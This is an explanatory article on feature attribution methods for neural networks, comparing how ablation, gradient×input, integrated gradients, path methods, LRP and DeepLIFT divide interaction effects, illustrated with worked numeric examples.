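# How feature attribution methods handle interactions between units and multiple outputs

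## What an attribution score is and what every method must choose

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For example, the input might be a photograph and the output the label an image classifier gave it. A clinician might use the numbers to see whether a model's diagnosis depends on the tissue or on something irrelevant in the scan. Researchers also apply these methods to components inside the model to find out which ones produce a given behavior.

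Attribution scores would be easy to define if each part contributed separately. But often some of the output appears only when several parts are present together, and most models have more than one output to ask about.

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image goes in as pixel brightnesses. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers called its embedding. The network then applies a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers x by a grid of weights W, adds a list of constants s, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each result, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is therefore σ(Wx + s), and each number in it is the activation of one neuron. Training sets W and s, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. Transformers, the design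 behind most language models, also contain attention heads, which move information between token positions. The last layer gives a raw score, called a logit, for each class or possible next token, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Joint effects enter through the nonlinear function σ. Without it, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, with a separate term for each input. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, then subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. Its activation is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so neither input has any effect alone. Attention also produces joint effects, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

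Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the list of slopes of an output with respect to each input. A slope tells how fast the output changes when one input moves slightly and the others hold still; Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe gradients as measuring sensitivity to small input changes. One backward pass through the network yields all the slopes at once, which makes them cheap. For a function small enough to check by hand, take

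f = x1 + x1·x2², at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3.

The output is 2 + 2·9 = 20. The slope for x1 is 1 + x2² = 10 and the slope for x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 12. Raising x2 from 3 to 3.01 therefore adds about 0.12. Raising x2 from 0 to 3 adds 18, or 6 per unit, which is half the slope at the end point. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for language models, explains that the gradient is the slope of a tangent, which touches the curve at one point, whereas a finite change needs the slope of a secant, the line through two points.

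### Units, target and baseline

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the main families of methods and concluded that all of them make assumptions. Some assumptions apply to only one family, such as the path along which a method adds up gradients, but three decisions are common to every method.

The units are the things that receive scores. They may be pixels or patches in an image, tokens or sentences in a text, or neurons, attention heads or layers inside a network. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers use nearly the same techniques to score inputs and internal components, in both cases by removing units, taking gradients or fitting a linear approximation. The size of the units affects which interactions an analyst can find. Two tokens that make up a surname may have no effect separately but a large effect together, and an analyst who treats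 the surname as one unit will not find that interaction.

The target is the single number to explain. Each score is a share of that number, so for a model with fifty thousand outputs, we must first choose one output or combine several into one number. The target can be one class's logit, a probability, or a margin, which is the difference between two logits and is used to explain why the model ranked one answer above another.

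The baseline is the reference value that stands for a unit's absence. A network with a fixed set of inputs cannot run with one missing, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it with something else. Common choices are zero, the average over the data, a value from another example, or a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice matters with the function x1·x2 at (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), the output rises by 1, changing either input alone has no effect, and the methods they apply give each input a half. Measured from (1, 0), x1 has not changed, so x2 receives the whole 1. Both attributions are correct for the same model and prediction because each measures the change from a different baseline.

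No baseline is neutral. A classifier can react to a black or gray patch too, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out. For text, that paper replaces a word with a mask token, so that "green" disappears from "He is a green hand", and it regards the result as a clean baseline. Whether it is clean depends on the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses a mask token, because its own model was trained on many masked tokens. Models that generate text from left to right, as most large language models do, have no such trained baseline. For them, a zero embedding or a padding token is an unfamiliar input, and part of any score may reflect the model's reaction to that unfamiliarity.

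A language-model example from Liang and colleagues illustrates all three decisions. Their units are chosen tokens of a prompt. Their target is the log-probability of a fixed response, summed over its tokens. For the baseline, they replace every chosen token with an end-of-sequence token and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. One of their prompts mentions William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton and asks about "the author of the play". The names are the candidate answers and the phrase specifies the role, so one would naturally expect the names and the phrase to have a joint effect.

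### Individual effects and dividends

Once these decisions are made, the size of every joint effect can be calculated by arithmetic. Let N be the set of all units. For any subset S, f(S) is the value of the target when the units in S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. Then f(N) is the model's actual output, and f(∅) is its output at the baseline.

The individual effect of unit i is f({i}) − f(∅), the change from switching on that unit alone. For two units, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint change after subtracting both individual effects:

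f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅).

For three units, one subtracts the three individual effects and also the three pairwise interactions, and so on upward. The general formula is an alternating sum over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself:

D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), summed over T ⊆ S,

where |S| is the number of units in S. The sign is plus when T lacks an even number of S's units and minus when it lacks an odd number. D(S) is the dividend of S, or Harsanyi dividend, after the game theorist John Harsanyi; mathematicians know it as a Möbius coefficient. For a single unit the formula gives back the individual effect.

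With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the function above needs four evaluations:

| Units present | x1 | x2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 20 |

The individual effect of x1 is 2 and that of x2 is 0, so the dividend of the pair is 20 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 18. Of the output of 20, x1 produces 2 alone, and the other 18 appears only when both are present. The formula uses only the end points, so any function with the same four values has the same dividends, whatever its exponent on x2. The split also depends on the baseline. If x2's baseline is 1 instead of 0, x1 alone gives 2 + 2·1 = 4, and the same 20 splits into 4 and 16.

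That the parts add up to the total is no accident of the example. For any function and any number of units,

f(N) − f(∅) = the sum of all individual effects and all dividends of two or more units.

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, state the identity for the change between any two inputs, and *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) proves the underlying fact in one line. To derive the identity, we sum D(S) over every subset S, including the empty one. Each f(T) appears once for every S that contains T, with a plus sign if S has an even number of units outside T and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If m units lie outside T, these signs sum to (1 − 1)^m by the binomial theorem, which is 0 whenever m is at least 1. Only f(N), where m = 0, remains. The empty set's term in the sum is f(∅), and moving it to the other side gives the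 identity.

Computing all the dividends requires evaluating the model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n units. That takes 1,048,576 evaluations for 20 units and is infeasible for a prompt of a few hundred tokens. Practical methods estimate the dividends, compute them only for small sets, or divide them implicitly without computing them.

### Ablation counts a joint effect more than once

The most direct way to score a unit is ablation, which means setting the unit to its baseline, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how far the target falls. When the unit is part of the input, ablation is usually called occlusion, after early computer vision work that covered parts of an image with gray squares.

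In the example, removing x1 takes the output from 20 to 0, so x1 scores 20. Removing x2 takes it from 20 to 2, so x2 scores 18. The scores total 38, which is 18 more than the output. The extra 18 is the inputs' joint effect, which ablation counts in full for each input because removing either one eliminates it.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved the general rule while comparing fourteen methods: ablation gives a unit its individual effect plus the entire dividend of every set it belongs to. A joint effect of k units therefore enters the total k times. They also offer an everyday version. Suppose a model scores how much a scene looks like a study room by

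3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three in view the score is 5. The book contributes 3 alone, and the three objects together contribute a further 2. No pair has any joint effect, since a book and a desk without a lamp still score 3. Ablation gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2. That makes 9, with the joint 2 counted three times.

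These scores correctly measure the effect of removing a unit, since the output does fall by 20 when x1 is removed. They fail only as a division of the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about components inside transformers. Switching one component from its baseline to its actual value, with the rest at baseline, measures its effect alone. Removing the same component from the full run measures that effect plus its interaction with everything else. The first procedure gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 0, while the second gives them 20 and 18.

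Ablation can also undercount the effects of units that duplicate one another, because their dividends can be negative. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, with baseline 0. Each input has an individual effect of 1 and their dividend is −1, so the total is 1. Removing either input leaves the output unchanged, so ablation scores both at 0, although together they account for the whole output.

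*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. Yet ablating all three changes the margin between the right and the wrong name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each one alone, so an analyst who relied on single ablations would underrate both groups.

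### Where the approaches part

Scores have completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, when they sum to the target's value minus its value at the baseline. Ablation scores lack it, since they sum to 38 here instead of 20. Completeness constrains only the sum, so giving all 20 to x2 would satisfy it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as measured by a stated test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of test matters.

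The units, target and baseline determine the 2 and the 18, but methods can still differ in how they assign the 18, which is the joint effect of x1 and x2. They can split it equally between x1 and x2, split it in proportion to something such as the exponents, or report it as a separate score for the pair. How much this choice matters in practice depends on how large joint effects are in real models, which is an empirical question. Units inside a network are harder to score because a neuron in an early layer acts through neurons in later ones, and it is unclear how to treat a unit whose whole effect passes through others. A model with thousands of outputs also requires a choice of which output, or combination of outputs, to explain. Even scores that add up correctly may not reflect what the model computes, and it is unclear which test would settle whether they do.

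## Gradient-based methods

Gradients take far less computation than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for each unit. Salek and Enguehard (2025) timed several methods on photographs in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*. Multiplying the gradient by the input took less than a second per image, occlusion about 30 seconds, and an estimate of Shapley values, which average over many subsets of units, about a minute. Gradients are also exact for very small changes, so they are enough for a user who wants to know how a prediction responds to a slight edit. They exist for anything on which the target depends smoothly, so a neuron in the middle of the network is as easy to score as a pixel.

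### Slopes at the actual input

The plain gradient scores unit i by the slope ∂f/∂xi at the actual input, so the scores for f = x1 + x1·x2² are the 10 and 12 found earlier. These scores don't depend on how far a unit is from its baseline or in which direction. The direction matters because, when the slope is positive, a unit above its baseline raised the target and a unit below it lowered the target.

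A benchmark on synthetic data in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) supports this. One of its tests keeps the features with positive scores and replaces the others with averages. On this test, plain gradients reached 0.096, barely above the 0.033 of random scores, while integrated gradients (defined below) reached 3.667. The gap was much narrower on the corresponding test that uses only the size of the scores, where plain gradients reached 0.838, integrated gradients 0.905 and random scores 0.593.

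Gradient×input multiplies each slope by the unit's distance from its baseline:

(xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi,

where x′i is the baseline value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the idea to linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value and the products are exact contributions. When the units are internal activations and the baseline comes from another run of the model, the same product is known as attribution patching.

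In the running example, the scores are 2·10 = 20 for x1 and 3·12 = 36 for x2, which total 56 for an output of 20. The excess comes from the joint term x1·x2², which equals 18. Differentiating this term with respect to an input and multiplying by that input gives the term times the input's exponent, so x1 receives 18 from it and x2 receives 36. With a baseline of zero, the total includes a product term as many times as the sum of its exponents. Here that is three times, compared with two for ablation.

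A slope can also miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output has risen from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so both gradient methods give a score of zero to the only input there is. This is saturation, and it is common in trained classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The output for the correct class climbs early and is nearly flat by the time the photograph is complete.

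### Averaging the slope along a line

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the straight line from the baseline:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

As t runs from 0 to 1, all units move together from their baseline values to their actual ones. In the saturation example the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2·1/2 = 1, the full change. In the running example the point at t is (2t, 3t), and

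- x1 receives 2 · ∫(1 + 9t²) dt = 2 · (1 + 3) = 8;
- x2 receives 3 · ∫(2 · 2t · 3t) dt = 3 · 4 = 12.

The scores total 20. When f is smooth along the line, they always sum to f(x) − f(x′), because their sum is the integral of f's rate of change along the line.

In practice, integrated gradients sums gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 evaluations, and comparing the sum of the scores with the true change in the output shows whether that was enough. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) applies the method between adjacent layers of a network. If a layer computes max(0, Wz) from activations z, with no added constants and a baseline of zero, then shrinking z leaves every gradient unchanged. One evaluation is then enough, and integrated gradients equals gradient×input.

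### Why the exponents decide the split

Of the joint 18, integrated gradients gives 6 to x1 and 12 to x2, in proportion to their exponents of 1 and 2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the general rule. Let T be the value of a product of powers of the units, let mi be the exponent of unit i and M the sum of the exponents, and set the baseline to zero. At t, every unit has shrunk by the factor t. The slope with respect to unit i is therefore mi · (T/xi) · t^(M−1). Multiplying by xi leaves mi·T·t^(M−1), and the integral of t^(M−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M. Unit i receives

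(mi/M) · T.

An analytic function is the sum of such terms in its Taylor series around the baseline, so this rule, together with linearity and a continuity condition, determines the scores for every analytic function. Applying the method twice gives integrated Hessians, which score pairs of units.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the proportional split using the example x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2, 2). Shapley values divide the output equally, whereas integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, which they find more equitable. But the exponents depend on how the data was recorded. If the second input of the running example were z = x2², with value 9, the function would be x1 + x1·z and the scores would be 11 and 9 instead of 8 and 12, although the model's behavior and the dividend of 18 would be the same.

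Many networks contain functions, such as max, that have no Taylor series at their creases. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline 0, integrated gradients assigns the entire change of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". For max(x1, x2) with equal inputs and the same baseline, the line runs along the crease, where the gradient does not exist, so integrated gradients is undefined.

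### What the axioms establish

Nothing so far requires a straight line. A path method adds up slopes along any route γ(t) from baseline to input, giving unit i

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (γ(t)) · γi′(t) dt.

The scores sum to 20 along every smooth path, but how the joint effect is split between x1 and x2 depends on the path. Raising x1 to 2 first and then x2 to 3 gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 18. In the opposite order, x1 gets 20 and x2 gets 0. Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate this geometrically in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For x1·x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), one score is the area under the path and the other is the area above it.

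The case for the straight line rests on axioms, conditions that any reasonable score should meet. One is completeness, and another is implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any unit that the function does not depend on. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, to conclude that only path methods, or averages of them, satisfy all four.

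*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman considered only costs that never fall as demand grows and shares that are never negative. Neither restriction holds for neural networks, and without them the axioms allow paths that double back. In the running example, one such path starts at (0, 0), raises x2 to 3, raises x1 to 2, lowers x2 to 0 and lowers x1 to 0. This loop gives x1 a score of 18 and x2 a score of −18. The path then follows the straight line to (2, 3), which brings the totals to 26 and −6. All four axioms hold, but x2 gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output on this range.

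Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the function never falls as units move from baseline to input, no score may be negative. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which no unit reverses direction. For internal units, however, the new axiom can exclude conductance, a version of integrated gradients for neurons that Lundstrom and colleagues also use. Conductance moves the input in a straight line and follows each neuron's activation as it changes, and that activation may overshoot its final value and then return to it.

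Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only route that treats symmetric units equally, but Lerma and Lucas constructed a counterexample. The symmetry condition applies only when two interchangeable units have the same baseline value and the same actual value, so the route may bend in all other cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap by requiring scores to stay the same when an input's unit of measurement changes, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Every problem can then be rescaled so that all baselines are 0 and all inputs are 1. Because the same route must work for every problem, symmetry forces the units to have equal values at every point along it, and scaling back gives a straight line. The proof assumes a single monotone route, so it does not rule out Shapley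 values, which meet the same conditions but average over all orders of switching units on.

### The argument from coordinates

Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* proposes a different fifth axiom for activations inside a network. A layer's activations form a vector, and in the post's view no set of axes for describing it is privileged. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the vector, all other coordinates become zero. The axiom requires the first coordinate to receive the whole score and the others none.

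The post sketches a proof that only the straight line complies. Let u be the coordinate along the line from the baseline to the actual activations, L its final value and r the distance from that line, and consider the function

h = u · exp(−c·r²), with c > 0.

On any route, u receives the integral of exp(−c·r²) with respect to u. On the straight line, r is 0, so u receives L, the whole output. On a monotone route that leaves the line, the exponential is below 1 for part of the way, so u receives less than L. By completeness, the sideways coordinates receive the remainder, even though they end at zero. Averaging over several monotone routes does not cancel the remainder, because it is never negative.

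The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the route stays the same when the axes turn, which the axiom does not state. If we instead apply a path method afresh in the new coordinates, every monotone method satisfies the axiom, because the sideways coordinates start and end at zero and a monotone route cannot move them away and back. With activations (2, 3) and the running example as the function, even the method that raises one unit after the other gives scores of 20 and 0 in the turned coordinates. If we keep the original route, x1 first and then x2, and only describe it in the new coordinates, the scores are about 18.6 and 1.4, which violates the axiom.

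The argument therefore needs a stronger axiom, that the path must rotate with the axes. This axiom makes the exponential function unnecessary, because every monotone path is straight in the rotated coordinates and stays straight when the axes are rotated back. The argument also starts from Friedman's theorem, so it requires non-decreasing positivity. Apollo Research's conclusion follows once both assumptions are added.

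The conclusion is more useful for some units than for others. Rotating the axes makes sense for a layer whose directions matter more than its individual neurons, but it makes little sense for a patient's age and blood pressure, where the natural test is to change each input's unit of measurement. Even within a network, a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately gives the neuron axes a special role. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose, and they present their axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is preferable.

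### Choosing the baseline

None of these arguments establishes which baseline to use, but the choice matters because the factor (xi − x′i) gives a score of zero to any unit that equals its baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar contributes nothing to the explanation of the patient's risk. Similarly, a black baseline makes the black jets in one of Salek and Enguehard's photographs look unimportant, even though they are the objects to classify.

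Inside a network, neither zero nor the average activation is clearly the right baseline. Apollo Research notes that a layer's average output generally differs from its output at the average input, so scores that use average activations as the baseline do not add up consistently from one layer to the next. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that any assignment of credit compares what happened with some alternative, so a baseline is part of the question. Erion and colleagues avoid relying on a single one. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the data:

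The expected gradients attribution for feature i, EGi, is the average of (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) over random baselines x′ and random t between 0 and 1.

Each draw picks both a baseline and a point on the line from that baseline to the input, so using many baselines takes no more computation than using one. The scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If the baseline in the running example is (0, 0) half the time and (2, 0) the other half, the score for x1 is the average of 8 and 0, which is 4, and the score for x2 is the average of 12 and 18, which is 15. They sum to 19, which is the output of 20 minus the average baseline output of 1.

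On the synthetic benchmark, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 tests, though usually by a small margin (3.731 against 3.667 on the test described above). Expected gradients requires choosing a distribution instead of a baseline, and that choice is easier to defend when the data represent the cases a user would compare with.

### Slopes far from the input

A commenter on Apollo Research's post, who also rejects completeness as a goal, sees no reason to care about the slope at the baseline. The objection is reasonable, because points on the line from the baseline to the input, such as a half-dimmed photograph or a blend of two token embeddings, may be unlike anything in the training data. But in a saturated model, the slopes near the input are close to zero, and the change to be explained happens elsewhere on the line.

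One compromise is to weight points on the line unevenly. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) multiplies the slope at t by a chosen function g(t). With g(t) = 2t, which favors points near the input, the running example gives 11 and 18. The individual effect stays at 2, while the joint effect grows from 18 to 27 and is still split one to two. Weighting changes how much joint effects count but not how each product term is divided. Completeness also no longer holds in general, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) defines a residual to measure the violation.

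Changing the route changes how the joint effect is divided. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as the most widely used path method, but there are many others. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the units with the smallest slopes first, to avoid picking up noise. In the running example, following this rule literally moves x2 all the way to 3 while x1 is still 0, because x2's slope is 0 there. Then x1 moves and receives all 20. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds an image's main structural components first, so which pixels share a joint effect depends on when each component is added.

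Some variants change more than the path. *FRInGe* (2026) tests a version of manifold integrated gradients whose path starts and ends at a generative model's reconstructions of the images. This version averages the gradients of a probability instead of integrating those of a logit.

Salek and Enguehard choose paths that avoid steep regions of the model. They want the absolute values of the scores to sum to the absolute change in output, so that large positive and negative scores cannot cancel. They state a theorem that a path meets this condition exactly when it is a shortest path in a geometry derived from the model's slopes. The function x1 − x2 is a counterexample to the theorem. At (2, 1) with baseline 0, every path gives scores of 2 and −1, whose absolute values total 3, while the output changes by 1. The condition therefore rules out legitimate negative evidence. In the running example,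 every monotone path meets the condition, including those that give 2 and 18 or 20 and 0, so the condition does not determine how to divide the joint effect.

Their experiment is more favorable to their method. On 100 photographs, masking the pixels that it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.27 across masking levels, compared with 0.21 for integrated gradients. They report no confidence intervals. Each explanation took about 14 minutes, while integrated gradients took about a second. Gradient×input also scored 0.21, so on this test averaging the slope along a line, as integrated gradients does, worked no better than taking it once at the input.

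## Relevance propagation

Gradient×input multiplies slopes together through every layer, and in deep networks the result can look almost like random noise. Relevance propagation also needs only one backward pass, but it passes back portions of the output, called relevance, instead of slopes. It divides the target's value among the neurons that produced it, then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons below, and continues down to the input. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 as layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP.

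The main argument for LRP is conservation. If every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, each layer's relevance sums to the target, so the scores are complete for the input and for every hidden layer. Analysts can also choose a separate rule for each kind of layer to reduce noise where it arises. LRP also takes little compute. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the number of passes it needs does not grow with prompt length.

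### Four rules for one layer

Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, meaning i's activation times the weight that connects them. Let z_j be the sum of all contributions to j, including j's constant, and let R_j be j's relevance. The simplest rule, the 0-rule, divides R_j in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

A nonlinear function with a single input, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU), passes its relevance on unchanged.

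The 0-rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 and −4.99, then z_j is 0.01 and the two inputs get 500 and −499 times the neuron's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j.

With ε = 0.1, the two multiples shrink to about 45 and −45, but about 91% of the neuron's relevance is lost.

The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions:

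R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1,

where z⁺ keeps only the positive contributions and z⁻ only the negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions receive nothing. This version is also known as the z⁺-rule, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that it is the same rule as one called Excitation Backprop.

The γ-rule favors positive contributions less strictly. For activations that are never negative, it is

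R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ · z_kj⁺) · R_j.

With γ = 0 this is the 0-rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺-rule.

A network with two layers shows how the rules differ. It has inputs a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, a), h2 = max(0, b + c − 1), f = h1 − h2.

The output is 3 − 1 = 2. With a baseline of 0, input a has an individual effect of 3 and is not part of any interaction. Inputs b and c have no individual effects, but their joint dividend is −1 because h2 is active only when both are present.

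Under the 0-rule, h1 receives 3 and h2 receives −1. All of h1's relevance goes to a. The contributions to h2 are 1 from b, 1 from c and −1 from the constant, which sum to 1, so b and c each receive −1 and the constant receives 1. The total relevance is still 2, but the relevances of the inputs alone sum to 1. The interaction counts in full for both b and c, as in ablation, and the constant's relevance makes up the difference. Achtibat and colleagues consider this relevance preserved, since a constant can be treated as another neuron.

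Under the z⁺-rule, h1 makes the only positive contribution to the output, so it receives the full relevance of 2 and passes it to a. Both b and c score 0. The score of a is therefore its own 3 plus the −1 from the interaction between b and c, which does not involve a. Deng and colleagues show that the αβ-rule generally assigns interactions among units that all contribute negatively to units that contribute positively. A user could not tell from these scores that b and c had lowered the output.

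| Rule | a | b | c | constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.40 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| z⁺-rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The γ-rule misplaces some of the same credit. Raising β restores h2 to the explanation but exaggerates the contributions of both h1 and h2. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output neuron passes a relevance of 4 to h1 and −2 to h2.

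### Why the basic rule is gradient×input

In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, the 0-rule gives the same scores as gradient×input. To see why, let c_j = R_j / h_j be the relevance of neuron j per unit of its activation h_j. An active ReLU neuron has h_j = z_j, so the 0-rule becomes

R_i = h_i · Σ_j w_ij · c_j, and therefore c_i = Σ_j w_ij · c_j,

where w_ij is the weight from i to j and the sum covers the active neurons. This is exactly how slopes pass backward through the network. At the output, the relevance is f itself, so c starts at 1, which is also the slope of f with respect to itself. Every c_i is then the slope of f with respect to h_i, and R_i is that slope times the activation. The ε-rule gives almost the same scores when ε is small. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this equivalence to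 argue that LRP shares the weaknesses of gradient×input. For example, both give a saturated input a score of zero.

LRP also has an implicit baseline of zero. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They shifted the pixel values to between −1 and 0 and adjusted the constants in the first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. The LRP scores still changed. The same happens in the small network if we record b as b′ = b − 1. Then h2 = max(0, b′ + c), b′ is 0, and the 0-rule gives b′ a score of 0 instead of −1.

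### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input and on an explicit baseline. It records the difference in each neuron's activation between the two runs and divides the difference in the output among the neurons. Instead of slopes, it uses multipliers. A multiplier is one neuron's contribution to another, divided by the first neuron's difference. Multipliers combine through layers as slopes do, so one backward pass is again enough. Constants receive no share of the output difference because they are equal in both runs.

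For a nonlinear function y of one number z, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δz, where Δ is the change from the baseline run. In the small network with baseline 0, the input to h2's ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its activation rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1/2, so b and c each score −0.5. Input a scores 3, for a total of 2. The interaction now counts once, split equally between b and c because they contribute equally to h2. Deng and colleagues show that, within a single neuron, the Rescale rule divides interactions exactly as integrated gradients does.

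The Rescale rule also handles saturation. Suppose the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q), with p = q = 1 and a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Gradient×input and ablation both give each input a score of 0, whereas the Rescale rule gives each 0.5. The rule also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. Just above the threshold of a ReLU with a bias of −10, gradient×input gives the input a score of about 10 and the bias a score of −10, while the Rescale score for the input rises continuously from 0.

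The Rescale rule can still miss an interaction. Take min(p, q) at p = 3 and q = 1, which a network can compute as

p − max(0, p − q).

The ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its multiplier is 1. It passes 3 to p and −1 to q, and after the subtraction p scores 3 − 3 = 0 and q scores 1. The smaller input, q, gets all the credit, as it does with integrated gradients, although the output would be 0 without p.

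Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule for such cases, which treats the positive and negative contributions to a ReLU as two groups. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the positive group's effect as the average of what it adds before the negative group and what it adds after it. In the example, the positive contribution of 3 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 if it comes first. If the −1 comes first, the output stays at 0 until the 3 raises it to 2. The average is 2.5, and the same calculation gives −0.5 for the negative group. After the subtraction, p scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and q scores 0.5.

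These averages are the Shapley values of the two groups, as *ISeeU* (2019) observes in an application to intensive-care data. Deep SHAP uses similar layer-by-layer rules to approximate Shapley values for the whole network. But RevealCancel averages only over the two groups. It divides credit within each group in proportion to each input's contribution, so it treats an interaction between two positive inputs, such as b and c above, the same way the Rescale rule does.

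### The loss of class information

For image classifiers, practitioners often preferred the z⁺-rule because its maps were much cleaner than gradient maps. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that many of the z⁺-rule's maps hardly depended on the class they were supposed to explain. In the image classifier VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. The maps also changed little when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of later layers.

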